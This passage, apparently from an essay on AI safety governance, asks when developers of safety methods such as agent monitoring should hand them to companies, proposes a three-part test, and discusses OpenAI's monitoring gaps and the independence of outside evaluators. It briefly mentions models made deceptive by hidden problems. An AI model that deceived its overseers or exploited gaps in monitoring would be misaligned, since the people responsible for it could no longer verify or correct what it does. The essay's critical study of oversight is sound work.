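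A company that takes over a method may keep only the profitable part. Anthropic, for example, kept its evaluations but dropped its pledge to pause. Some early developers should therefore stay outside and check how companies use the method, because they can ask questions that a company would rather avoid. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's own timeline of the incident begins on 12 May. An evaluator that does not depend on the company for money can more easily object to such limits. But if it only runs tests that the company would have run anyway, its work just replaces the company's own spending.

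Joining a company gives a researcher access to its models and a chance to influence decisions before they are final. The forum author thinks it is important for people who care about preventing catastrophe to do this work, because others might hide problems in ways that make models deceptive. But a researcher makes little difference by taking a job that someone equally good would have done, and may save the company money on hiring.

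Working at a company also changes how people reason. In *What just happened?*, Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes how John Schulman presented WebGPT, which let language models search the web, as a safety project because looking things up might make the models more honest. Several researchers who cared about safety worked on it, and it became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo also found no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there. Ngo considers willingness to criticise one's employer in public basic to integrity for anyone who leads a movement.

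Handing a method over to companies is the best default for the people who built it, as long as somebody independent keeps checking how they use it. Joining a company is a good choice for someone who can get a job with real authority, such as the power to stop a training run, and who would leave if the company took that authority away. Someone who would only help an existing team work a little faster can probably do more elsewhere.

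### A test for handing over

Early developers can hand over a method when it meets three conditions:

- **Companies fund it.** Several companies should pay for regular use from their ordinary budgets, and keep paying after the publicity that first alarmed them has faded.
- **Outsiders can check its use.** They need to see where a company applies the method, what it finds and what the company does about it.
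- **The safety-critical part survives without its founders.** This is the part that prevents serious harm even when it costs the company money. It should last through a change of leadership and at least one occasion when using it delays something the company wants.

OpenAI's monitoring of its agents partly meets the first condition. The company pays substantially for it, but by November 2026 had required it this widely for only a few months. Checking its use is harder. Before July, an outsider who knew only that OpenAI monitored its models could not have known that the monitoring excluded the most dangerous tests. Apollo Research's embedded assessment should help, but it lasts only four months.

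The safety-critical part is the requirement to stop work when nobody can rule out a serious problem, and its future is uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four recent departures from OpenAI, including its heads of safety systems and of ethics. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July, which OpenAI disputes. The requirement may survive these changes, but outsiders will have good evidence of whether it has only when an alert interrupts an important training run and the people who wrote the requirement are no longer there to defend it.

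A group can hand over part of its work and keep the rest. The developers of a monitoring method, for example, could give companies the software now, stop improving it, and keep a small team to check where companies use it and how they respond to alerts. Before a company adopts the method, the developers should decide what would count as a successful handover. Afterwards, they may be tempted to declare success too early to get the credit, or to find reasons to stay to keep their jobs.
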